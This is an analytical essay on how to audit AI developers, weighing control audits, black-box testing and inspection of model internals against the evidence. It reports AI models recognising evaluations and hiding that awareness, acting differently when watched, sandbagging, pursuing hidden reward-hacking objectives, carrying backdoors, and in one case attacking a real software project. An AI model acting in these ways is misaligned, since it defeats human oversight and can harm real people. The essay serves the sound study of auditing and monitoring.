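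In August 2026, the IAASB proposed removing the requirement that auditors perform direct checks, known as substantive procedures, on every material item whatever the risk. According to XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter for auditors, the IAASB wants to reinforce its newer and more robust rules for assessing risk. The IAASB's *Exposure Draft for the Audit Evidence and Risk Response Project Overall* (2026) sets a 15 December deadline for comments, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for late 2027.

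If the change goes through, advocates of model inspection could no longer tell developers that financial auditors always check material items directly. The change would matter most for items that auditors consider low-risk. An auditor would struggle to classify a new frontier model as low-risk if its developer thought it might help someone build a weapon.

### The audit risk formula

Auditors often use a simple formula to plan how much direct checking they need:

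audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on something that is materially wrong. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss such an error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's direct checks also miss it.

Suppose a retailer's stock records have an 80% chance of containing a material error before any controls operate. The controls miss 25% of such errors, and the auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. The highest acceptable detection risk is 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.25), or 25%. The auditor's stock count therefore has to catch at least three-quarters of the errors that get past the controls.

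Suppose the auditor never counts any stock. Detection risk is then 1, because the auditor will miss every error that the controls miss. Audit risk rises to 0.80 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%. To bring it back to 5%, the controls could miss at most 6.25% of errors, a quarter of the 25% they miss now.

Suppose an AI developer's new model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability that requires extra safeguards. A regulator will accept a 1% chance that such a model passes the audit and reaches customers without those safeguards. The table shows how reliable the release gate must be at different detection risks. The last column uses the formula for clean samples to show how many dangerous models the gate would have to stop in a row to show with 95% confidence that it is reliable enough.

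| Detection risk | Share of dangerous models the gate may miss | Dangerous models it must stop in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no direct check) | 2% | 149 |
| 50% | 4% | 74 |
| 10% | 20% | 14 |

Harmless models don't count towards the last column, because letting them through doesn't show that the gate would stop a dangerous one. No developer has 149 dangerous models to test its gate on. Getting even 14 would be difficult, but a developer might manage it by building test models with known dangerous abilities.

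The formula is only a planning aid, because auditors estimate its terms by judgment, often only as "high", "medium" or "low". The percentages in these examples are invented. Multiplying the terms can also understate the overall risk when the terms share a cause. For example, a chief executive in a hurry might order a riskier model, weaken the gate and give the auditor less time, which would increase all three risks.

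The formula is a strong objection to the strict version of the argument, in which detection risk is 1. It is a much weaker objection to the moderate version, because sending prompts to a model is a direct check. The auditor would still need to know how many dangerous abilities those prompts miss and how many of the missed ones an inspection of the model's internals would find.

### Evidence from certified companies

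ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence on whether certified developers build safer models. Studies of older management-system standards suggest that certification is associated with modest improvements.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. They estimated that facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, spent about 25 fewer days a year in violation of pollution rules than they would have without certification. Well-run facilities are more likely to seek certification, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the researchers corrected for that difference.

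In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 California companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies certified to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that were not. The certified companies were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

Direct inspections appear to have had a larger effect on injuries. Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had chosen at random for inspection. They compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs by 26%. Inspection and ISO 9001 certification can't be compared fairly on these results, because ISO 9001 is not a safety standard and the regulator's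 inspectors could impose fines. The inspection study is still stronger evidence than the certification studies because the workplaces were selected at random.

These studies support a weak form of the second premise, that companies with audited management systems tend to perform somewhat better. But the developer in the example could miss no more than 2% of dangerous models, and none of the studies found anything close to that level of reliability.

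### Evidence on auditors' incentives

The experiment in Gujarat, in which researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, is a warning to both sides that a direct check is of little use if the auditor has a reason to misreport it. Auditors of the 473 factories in the study were already supposed to measure emissions themselves. Under the ordinary system, they reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates. When the researchers took their own measurements, they found that 59% did.

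The reforms included repeat measurements and, in the second year, higher pay for accurate readings. Factories with reformed audits cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest improvement. If the factories had let auditors see only their procedures for controlling smoke, no one could have repeated the measurements or paid auditors for accuracy. Rechecking a test of an AI model would likewise require access to the model.

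Other studies also suggest that auditors and the companies they visit respond to incentives. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed evidence from several fields:

- An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.
- A study of factory monitoring by the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found that its audits omitted several major violations, partly because managers screened the information and interviews that auditors received.
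- At 205 English hospitals, patients reported cleaner wards during periods when inspections took place.

Most of these problems would affect audits of controls at least as much as inspections of a model. An AI developer can prepare its staff for an interview more easily than it can prepare a model's weights for an examination.

Auditors seem to do better work when a regulator can inspect them. In many countries the PCAOB could inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's, kept its inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in the two groups of countries in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Those who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings.

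Auditors were not randomly assigned to countries, so other differences might explain part of the gap. The measures are also indirect, since nobody knows exactly which companies deserved a warning. Even so, Lamoreaux's findings fit with those from Gujarat, where auditors also did better work when someone might check it.

### Allegations about SOC 2 reports

In March 2026, an anonymous former client accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of faking much of the process. The client, writing as DeepDelver (2026), alleged that Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. According to the client, Delve then wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and audit firms signed them without doing independent work. Delve's customers included AI companies.

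DeepDelver analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports and found the same clumsy sentence about security software in 493 of them. Of these, 259 were Type 2 reports, which list the auditor's tests, and all 259 gave identical conclusions. For instance, each said the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customers had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did would be about 1 in 600,000.

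Delve's founders deny the allegations and call them a coordinated smear campaign, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that the company attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of common security measures, but they explain identical test results at 259 companies much less convincingly.

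Accountants had described a similar problem before the allegations appeared. In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, members of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2 warned that software vendors were pressing auditors to work faster and more cheaply. One member, Terry O'Brien of Schellman, said any five reports from some providers would be identical except for the client's logo. Most of the members work for firms that compete with cheaper providers, so they have an interest in saying this.

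The AICPA has since told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for copied reports, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). One file often doesn't reveal the problem, so the AICPA suggests comparing about five engagements led by different partners when a reviewer sees warning signs. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the firm broke professional standards.

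This should catch crude copying, but it would be less likely to catch a firm that used software to write 259 different reports about tests nobody performed, because the reviewers would still be comparing documents. Power's criticism applies here too, since the reviewer checks the auditor's records of the company's records of its controls. To catch the more careful fraud, someone would have to go back to a company and repeat a test, such as checking whether a departed customer's files were still on the server.

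SOC 2 audits are the closest thing in wide use to what the strict version of the argument proposes. The allegations show how hard it would be for a customer to notice an unreliable SOC 2 report, though they do not show that most reports are unreliable. A customer who reads that the auditor found "no exceptions" has no independent result to compare it with.

### Verifying controls without seeing internals

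The third premise holds for most of a developer's controls, because the evidence for them lies outside the model. For example, an auditor can compare the fingerprints of tested and released weights without learning what the weights contain. Gomez and colleagues point out that traditional IT and security auditing skills transfer well to the systems around a model. A developer could therefore choose from many more auditors for its controls than for the model itself.

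The premise fails for controls that act on the model's internals. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how to make nerve agents and presents this as its main safeguard. An auditor can confirm that the training took place and that the model no longer answers questions about nerve agents. But the training may only have suppressed the ability, and the auditor would need to fine-tune the model to find out.

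The same problem arises if a developer uses software that monitors a model's activations for signs of deception. The auditor can check that the monitor was running and that staff responded to its alerts. But to find out what the monitor misses, the auditor needs examples of deception and a way to see how the activations change.

A developer could offer to have its own staff run these tests while the auditor watches. The auditor would choose the examples and keep the results, and the weights would never leave the company. This is sensible, and may be the best arrangement available for many audits. However, it is inconsistent with the third premise, because the auditor would be relying on evidence from inside the model. Staff could also choose which version of the model to test, unless the auditor checked the fingerprint.

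Another option is for a separate team to secretly train a test model to have a dangerous ability and submit it to the developer's normal release process. If the safety team fails to find the ability, the auditor has direct evidence that the process is weak. The auditor would learn more about the process from ten such models than from ten clean release files, and would not need to see inside any of the developer's products.

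Testing controls with planted faults would considerably strengthen the case for auditing them, but a gate that catches every planted fault could still miss a natural one. An ability that someone adds deliberately may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training. The safety team might also recognise a test model and examine it more thoroughly than usual.

### Whether looking inside is worth the cost

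The case for the fourth premise is mostly practical. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as high in cost and in disruption to releases, and governance audits as low in both. Model audits need scarce specialists, secure equipment and repeated testing. These ratings concern internal auditors and cover every kind of model testing, so they don't isolate the extra cost of examining a model's internals. Gomez and colleagues also consider a combination of all three layers the most resilient option, despite its high total cost, so their comparison doesn't support dropping model audits.

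The premise depends on numbers like those in the following rough calculation. Suppose the developer from the earlier example, whose new models each have a 50% chance of being dangerous, has a gate that misses 4% of the dangerous ones. Then 2% of all releases are dangerous models that passed the gate. If an auditor with black-box access catches half of those, 1% of all releases are dangerous and undetected. If one in ten of these goes on to cause $1 billion of damage, the Illinois law's dollar threshold for a catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 million per release.

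Inspecting the internals would save an average of $500,000 per release if it caught half of the remaining dangerous models, but only $100,000 if it caught a tenth of them. At a cost of $300,000 per release, the inspection would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. Any extra risk of theft would count against it in both cases.

These figures are invented too, and a $1 billion limit on the damage is probably too low for some of the harms that worry people most. But the calculation shows that whether the fourth premise holds depends on how many dangerous models an inspection of the internals would catch after good controls and black-box tests had missed them. The cost of inspection and the secrecy of the weights can't settle it on their own.

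## What testing and inspecting the model add

Nobody has measured how often inspecting a model's internals would catch a dangerous frontier model that controls and black-box tests had missed. But researchers have compared auditors who could see model internals with auditors who couldn't. They have also found that models increasingly recognise tests, which makes black-box results harder to trust.

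### The debate over black-box access

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that developers should give auditors at least black-box access.

Casper and colleagues point out that a model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter. Ordinary test sets often miss rare failures such as backdoors, which cause harmful behaviour only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the refusal might come from the model or from a filter in front of it. If it comes from the filter, someone who steals the weights gets a model without that protection. Casper and colleagues want every audit report to disclose the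 auditor's access and methods so that readers can judge the result.

Cen and Alur compared testing the finished model with reading its training data, training procedure or "skeleton" (the design without the weights). The same data and procedure can produce very different models, so an auditor who reads only these can't tell how the finished model behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component. Just as a crash test works on any car, an auditor could run one black-box test on several developers' models and repeat it after each redesign, without learning many trade secrets.

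Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, but an auditor who read the training procedure might have questioned the weighting earlier. Cen and Alur still think auditors often don't need access to the whole training pipeline, because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to every system. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny.

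Neither paper supports the strict version of the argument for auditing controls, in which the auditor never touches the finished model.

### An audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and drops it only given strong evidence against it. Suppose a school's contract allows a chatbot at most one harmful reply per 1,000 conversations. The auditor could presume either that the chatbot complies or that it doesn't. The table shows the verdicts after 3,000 test conversations if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of wrongly dropping the presumption.

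| Harmful replies in 3,000 conversations | Auditor presumes compliance | Auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 6 | Pass | Fail |
| 7 or more | Fail | Fail |

A chatbot exactly at the limit would give about three harmful replies, but it could give six by chance, so an auditor who presumes compliance has to pass a chatbot that gives six. An auditor who presumes non-compliance fails a chatbot that gives even one, because a chatbot over the limit could easily give only one.

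The presumption also changes how much a developer wants to cooperate. If the auditor presumes compliance, the developer gains by offering little evidence, because a chatbot at five times the limit would pass about 74% of the time when tested on only 200 conversations. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, no chatbot can pass on fewer than 2,995 conversations, so the developer has a reason to provide more evidence.

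New York City's rules for hiring audits require enough data for a "statistically significant" result but don't specify which presumption the audit should test. A hypothesis test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool is fair, and it is, more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

Presuming non-compliance makes more sense for irreversible dangers, such as help with a bioweapon. This would delay some harmless models, but the developer has the most evidence and should have to produce it.

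### How much a clean test proves

The formula that gives the sample size for testing a control also works in reverse. If *n* independent test conversations are all clean, the highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table applies it to a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day.

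| Clean test conversations | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Software can run 300,000 short conversations fairly cheaply, but a person or another model has to grade them. If the grader detects only 80% of harmful replies, the bound rises by a quarter, to 3/(0.8*n*). Long tasks are much harder to test this way. If an AI agent takes an hour per attempt, 300,000 attempts would require 34 years of running time, although many copies could run at once.

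The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor who writes ten versions of each of 300 prompts has 3,000 conversations. If the model responds the same way to all ten versions of a prompt, the test supports a bound of 1%, not 0.1%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of conversation the auditor sampled. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and once one finds a prompt that works, thousands of people can copy it. For deliberate misuse, the auditor learns more from a skilled search, in which each attempt builds on the last, because it is more likely to find a failure than a random sample of the same size. But such a search doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

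An auditor who can use gradients has an advantage over most outside attackers. If a search using gradients also finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety, but it still doesn't give a failure rate.

### When a model recognises the test

Cen and Alur wrote that a black-box audit is certain to show how an AI system would really behave. That assumption is fair for software that scores job applications but not safe for frontier models, many of which show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise that they are, or may be, being tested. A model that does so may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this could directly undermine the value of evaluation evidence.

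*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

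A suspicion rate like 96% could greatly weaken the bound that the rule of three gives. Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 clean trials, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, those trials provide no evidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. That leaves 120 useful trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2.5%.

The auditor can't reliably identify those 120 trials by reading what the model writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

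The worst case assumes that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, which is only sometimes true. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

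Models can also look worse in tests than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety evaluations with real use, focusing on long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made good decisions less often in the evaluations than in comparable real situations.

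Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change in an agent's score when they told it only that it was being evaluated. The score changed substantially when they told it what the evaluation was meant to measure, and the direction of the change depended on whether the objective they gave was correct. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For instance, an agent that thinks it is in a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

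An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every score is too good, and shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought that nothing was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other companies' models and recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

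UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a report for which AISI interviewed 25 experts. They were divided over whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving produce meaningful evidence.

One remedy is to compare test results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but the auditor then needs the developer's logs. Another requires access to the model's internals. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for patterns in its activations that were associated with recognising a test, then suppressed those patterns and ran the tests again. In some cases the model misbehaved more often, although suppressing activations may also disturb other parts of its behaviour. An auditor with only black-box access could not have run this check.

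### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured whether an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or more computing power.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out one audit task from examples with known answers. They varied what the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They ran each combination 64 times and looked for ones that performed equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor could trade access for queries or the reverse.

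| | Fairness | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How large is the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups? | Is the reported answer genuine, or did the developer swap in the model's answer to a different input? | Did the model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
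| Access, from least to most | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Prediction; raw score; three hidden layers | Reply text; word probabilities; hidden layers at six depths |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power | Probes of 500 to 200,000 parameters | Probes of 500 to 100,000 parameters | Probes of about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

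Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. Goyal and colleagues gave the probe access to these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

For fairness, data and computing power mattered more than access. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it better by collecting more outputs. An auditor checking a hiring tool under New York City's law, for example, probably has little need for the tool's internals.

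The auditor needed more access to detect manipulated answers. Goyal and colleagues scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the probe always ranks manipulated answers as more suspicious than honest ones. Probes that saw only the model's prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input may help because it keeps traces of the original input that later layers lose.

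Even with every layer, the average score was only about 0.7. Adding queries helped until there were about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped. The simulation assumes that the auditor can reach the model only through the developer. An auditor who checks the model's digital fingerprint and then runs the model directly would have much less need to detect swapped answers.

For detecting lies, access to the model's layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could replace some of that access, but not all. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of probes with 100 transcripts and one layer. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Making a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts.

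The benefit of full access depended heavily on the model. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing layers. A rule that set the required access by testing one model could easily be wrong for another.

These scores were for the kind of lie in the probes' training data, where an instruction told the model to deceive the user about a simple fact. Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on new kinds of lies. In one, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer. In another, under similar pressure, the model chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the model changed its answer, the score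 fell to 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing.

Deeper access and more data sometimes made the probes worse at detecting new lies. The probes probably learned to recognise signs of the instruction to deceive rather than of lying in general. With more layers and more examples, they could fit those signs more closely.

The study has several limits as a guide to real audits:

- The researchers knew the right answers and could train probes on them. An auditor looking for lies in a new model has no such answer key.
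- Some of the charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which an auditor without the answers could not pick out.
- The classifiers were tiny, with five input features and synthetic data.
- Computing power meant the size of the probe, not the cost of searching for harmful outputs.
- Access stopped at activations, so the study doesn't measure what an auditor gains from gradients, fine-tuning or training data.

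Other methods might also do better with the same resources. Still, the study suggests that auditors and developers should work out what a particular audit needs before arguing about full access. A developer that refuses to hand over its weights might agree to reveal one layer's activations for a few thousand conversations. But none of the three tasks involves finding a dangerous ability, so the results can't show whether an auditor could find one without access to the model's internals.

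### Auditing games

Researchers can test auditors more realistically by planting a fault in a model and asking people to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues taught a language model about errors made by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of those errors. It learned to do what it had been taught would score well, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

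Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed to find it.

This result favours deeper access, but it doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data for documents about the errors. A developer could share training data without sharing its model's weights. One team without access is also too few to show that black-box auditors would usually fail.

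In December 2025, AISI published the results of another game, on detecting sandbagging (a model deliberately performing below its ability). One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did, even with methods that used the models' internals.

Further training was better at revealing what the models could do. Training on a single correct example of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. Many audits can be done without knowing that. For example, an auditor checking whether a model can help build a weapon needs to find the ability, regardless of why it didn't appear earlier. Permission to fine-tune the model may be more useful here than permission to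 read its activations.

*AuditBench* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. It did best with black-box tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent find more hidden behaviours.

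The agent may have used those tools badly, and a human expert might get more from them. But a developer deciding what access to give auditors has to consider what they can do with it today. These games suggest that training a model, searching its data or sending it many varied prompts can be at least as useful as looking at its activations.

### What inspection cannot establish

Inspecting a model's internals is more useful for raising suspicions than for ruling them out. If a probe flags nothing, the model may be honest, or it may lie in a way that the probe did not learn to detect. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 in Goyal and colleagues' study shows how much worse a probe can perform on such lies, and an auditor can't measure the drop for kinds of lie that nobody has labelled.

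Even a good probe produces many false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 95% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. In 10,000 replies, it would flag 9 or 10 lies and about 500 honest replies. Only about 2% of the flagged replies would be lies, so the auditor would need some other way to check each one.

Auditors also lack criteria for judging what they find, because the standards for AI developers don't specify which probe to use or what reading counts as a failure. Two competent auditors could train different probes on the same model and reach opposite conclusions, so a criterion based on probe readings would not be reliable in the IAASB's sense. For now, auditors should use activations mainly to decide what to test next. For example, if the activations suggest that a model has detected that it is being tested, the auditor can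 make the test more realistic and run it again.

As Cen and Alur point out, a trained model doesn't reveal its developer's reasoning or intentions, which are relevant to blame under much of American law. An auditor might discover that a model favours its developer's products but would need internal messages, training records or interviews to learn whether anyone intended it.

The methods may also stop working as models change. UK AISI concludes that existing ways of overseeing models largely work well today. But they depend partly on internal patterns that people can interpret, and future models may not have such patterns. The institute identifies more than 20 ways oversight could weaken and warns that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track the relevant properties.

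Researchers could estimate how much inspection adds by combining auditing games with tests of a company's controls. They would first send models with planted abilities through the developer's release gate. Black-box auditors would then examine the models that got through, and auditors with access to the internals would examine those whose planted abilities the black-box auditors missed.

In the earlier example, the dangerous models that passed both the gate and the black-box tests caused an expected loss of $1 million per release, and an inspection cost $300,000. The inspection would therefore have to catch at least 30% of those models to pay for itself. If 20 planted models reached the final stage and the inspectors caught 10, their true success rate could still be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The low end of that range is below 30%, so even that result would not quite establish that the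 inspection pays for itself.

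## Disclosure in repeated rounds

Developers and auditors usually argue about access before an audit starts, when neither side knows what evidence the audit will need. Iterative disclosure postpones part of that argument. The developer discloses evidence in rounds, using each round to answer questions from the previous one, and provides more sensitive evidence only if a question remains open.

### Repetition and depth

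Disclosure can be iterative in two ways. A company can repeat it over time, reporting on the same claim every few months as its models change. It can also disclose in more depth, providing more revealing evidence when its first answers don't settle a question. A company could do either without the other. If it published a shallow safety report every quarter for ten years, readers could follow trends, but only in what the company chose to report. An auditor given access to all its records just once would get good evidence, but about models the company would soon replace.

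A full cycle has six steps:

1. The company publishes a claim with some evidence for it.
2. Outsiders ask questions about the weak points.
3. The company supplies further evidence, privately if necessary.
4. The outsiders publish a review.
5. The company corrects the claim, changes what it does or explains why it disagrees.
6. The company updates the claim for its next models, and the questions start again.

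Suppose a developer says its monitoring software catches nearly all attempts by its own AI agents to get around security rules. An auditor asks for a figure, and the developer reports 95% in an internal test. The auditor asks who wrote the test cases, learns that the monitoring team did, reads 50 and finds most of them obvious. More documents won't show whether the software catches subtler attempts, so the auditor asks to write 200 new cases. If the software catches 190, the auditor can stop without seeing any model's weights. If it catches 120, the auditor has a good reason to investigate further, and the developer has something to fix before its next report.

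Someone has to decide when a question is closed. A company with that power can stop just before giving an embarrassing answer, but it may fear endless requests for its trade secrets if the outsiders decide.

### The EU's rule for reaching the model

Annex VII of the EU's AI Act sets out a compromise for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems. A notified body first examines the provider's technical documentation and, where relevant, the training and test data. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and it runs its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It may ask for the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. It must give reasons for the request, and trade secrets law still applies.

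This order protects a provider from an assessor who wants to look around out of curiosity. It also discourages the provider from refusing, because a notified body can't issue a certificate unless it can confirm that the system meets the requirements, and the provider can't sell the system without one.

The rule works less well for hidden faults. The notified body gets access to the model when the earlier evidence leaves a doubt, but a model with a well-concealed backdoor might pass every earlier test and leave no doubt. An assessor could reduce this problem by treating claims such as "the model has no hidden triggers" as ones that documents and ordinary tests can never settle. The rule will also apply to few of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, because most providers of systems for those uses will assess themselves.

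### Why silence can look bad

Most developers face no such rule, so they need another reason to answer questions. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of what is now called the unravelling argument.

Suppose companies' products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If every company is silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by proving its score. The companies that are still silent then score between 0 and 50, so customers assume 25. That gives every company above 25 a reason to prove its score, and the process repeats until customers take silence to mean a score of 0.

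Now suppose disclosure reduces each company's payoff by the equivalent of 10 points, through staff time and lost secrets. Let *t* be the score at which a company does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Silent companies are spread evenly from 0 to *t*, so customers assume they score *t*/2. A company at *t* gets *t* − 10 if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't. Setting these equal gives *t* = 20. Every company below 20 stays silent, and customers treat them all as if they scored 10.

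| Step | Free disclosure: assumed score of silent companies | Free disclosure: who gains by speaking | Cost of 10: assumed score of silent companies | Cost of 10: who gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Above 50 | 50 | Above 60 |
| 2 | 25 | Above 25 | 30 | Above 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 20 | Above 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 15 | Above 25 |
| End | 0 | Above 0 | 10 | Above 20 |

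Companies below a cut-off of twice the cost do not disclose. At a cost of 30, every company below 60 keeps quiet, and at a cost of 50, no company discloses. This is a good argument for auditing in more depth only when necessary. If a cheap first round settles most questions and the average cost falls from 10 to 4, the cut-off falls from 20 to 8, so more companies disclose.

### Assumptions that AI companies break

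The argument assumes that outsiders can verify what a company discloses, but developers' safety claims are often too vague for that. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that claims about losing control of AI are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence, much as scientists do, before anyone talks about verifying compliance. This is right for open scientific questions, such as whether a model would resist control. It is too pessimistic about ordinary promises, because an auditor does not need new science to find out, for example, whether a developer tested a model before releasing it.

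The argument also assumes that companies know their own scores and that customers know they do. A developer that has never tested for a danger has nothing to disclose, and outsiders often can't tell it apart from one that tested and disliked the result. Suppose half of all companies have never run a test, and disclosure is free. The silent group then includes the untested companies, which average 50, and the tested companies below the cut-off. The cut-off settles where it equals the group's average score, which is about 41, so about two-fifths of the tested companies stay silent even though disclosure is free. If companies had to run the test and report that they had done so, those with bad results could no longer pass as untested, even if the results stayed private.

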